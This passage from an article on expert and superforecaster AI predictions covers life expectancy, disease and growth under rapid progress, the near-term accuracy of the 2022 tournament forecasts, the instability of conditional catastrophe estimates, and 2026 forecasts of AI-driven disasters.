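*Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. That figure is not the chance of rapid progress, so it cannot be multiplied by the 10 percent risk to get an overall risk.

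#### A surprisingly familiar good outcome

The institute then asked about the benefits of AI, between June 16 and July 7, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's forecasts if progress is rapid:

- Life expectancy in the United States rises from 79 years to 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow.
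- Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria kill 500,000 people in 2050, compared with 1.65 million if progress is slow and about 2.5 million in 2023.
- Advanced economies grow by 5 percent in 2050, compared with about 2 percent a year recently. There is a one in ten chance of at least 10 percent growth.
- People's average rating of their own lives hardly changes. It was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6.

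These improvements would be large, but modest for a world in which machines have matched the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks since 2030. Amodei imagined the human lifespan doubling in much less time.

One explanation is that the experts expected laws, poverty and slow institutions to limit what AI can do, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Many panellists, for example, doubted that new treatments would greatly reduce deaths from disease where health systems were inadequate. Another explanation is that they accepted the assumption about AI but still predicted from past trends. Panellists who expected life satisfaction to stay flat often pointed out that it had barely changed during the financial crisis or the COVID pandemic.

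If the second explanation is right, forecasters keep their weirdness discount even when told to assume rapid progress. They may apply it to whatever comes next, and give too little probability to both catastrophe and spectacular success. We can't tell from the median forecasts alone which explanation is correct.

### Can anyone check these forecasts?

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so their short-term records give no reason to trust one group's estimate of catastrophe over the other's.

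Superforecasters and experts both sometimes underestimated AI. The superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The experts were closer, but a more accurate forecast about mathematics is weak evidence that they are also right about whether people can control AI.

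Conditional forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody can score them if the assumption proves false. They can also be unstable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the concerned participants to assume that AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median estimate of existential catastrophe was 37 percent when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17 percent when they spent about an hour. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. With only eleven people in a group, a few changes of mind can move the median a long way.

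Even reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the sceptics were right. The sceptics gave that outcome a probability of 99.88 percent, and the concerned group gave it 80 percent. Someone who had found the two groups equally credible should then favour the sceptics by only about five to four.

Forecasts of smaller disasters will be easier to check. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Both groups saw an even chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Such an event would also show whether a warning of that size leads governments to make AI safer, as many of the more hopeful forecasts assume.
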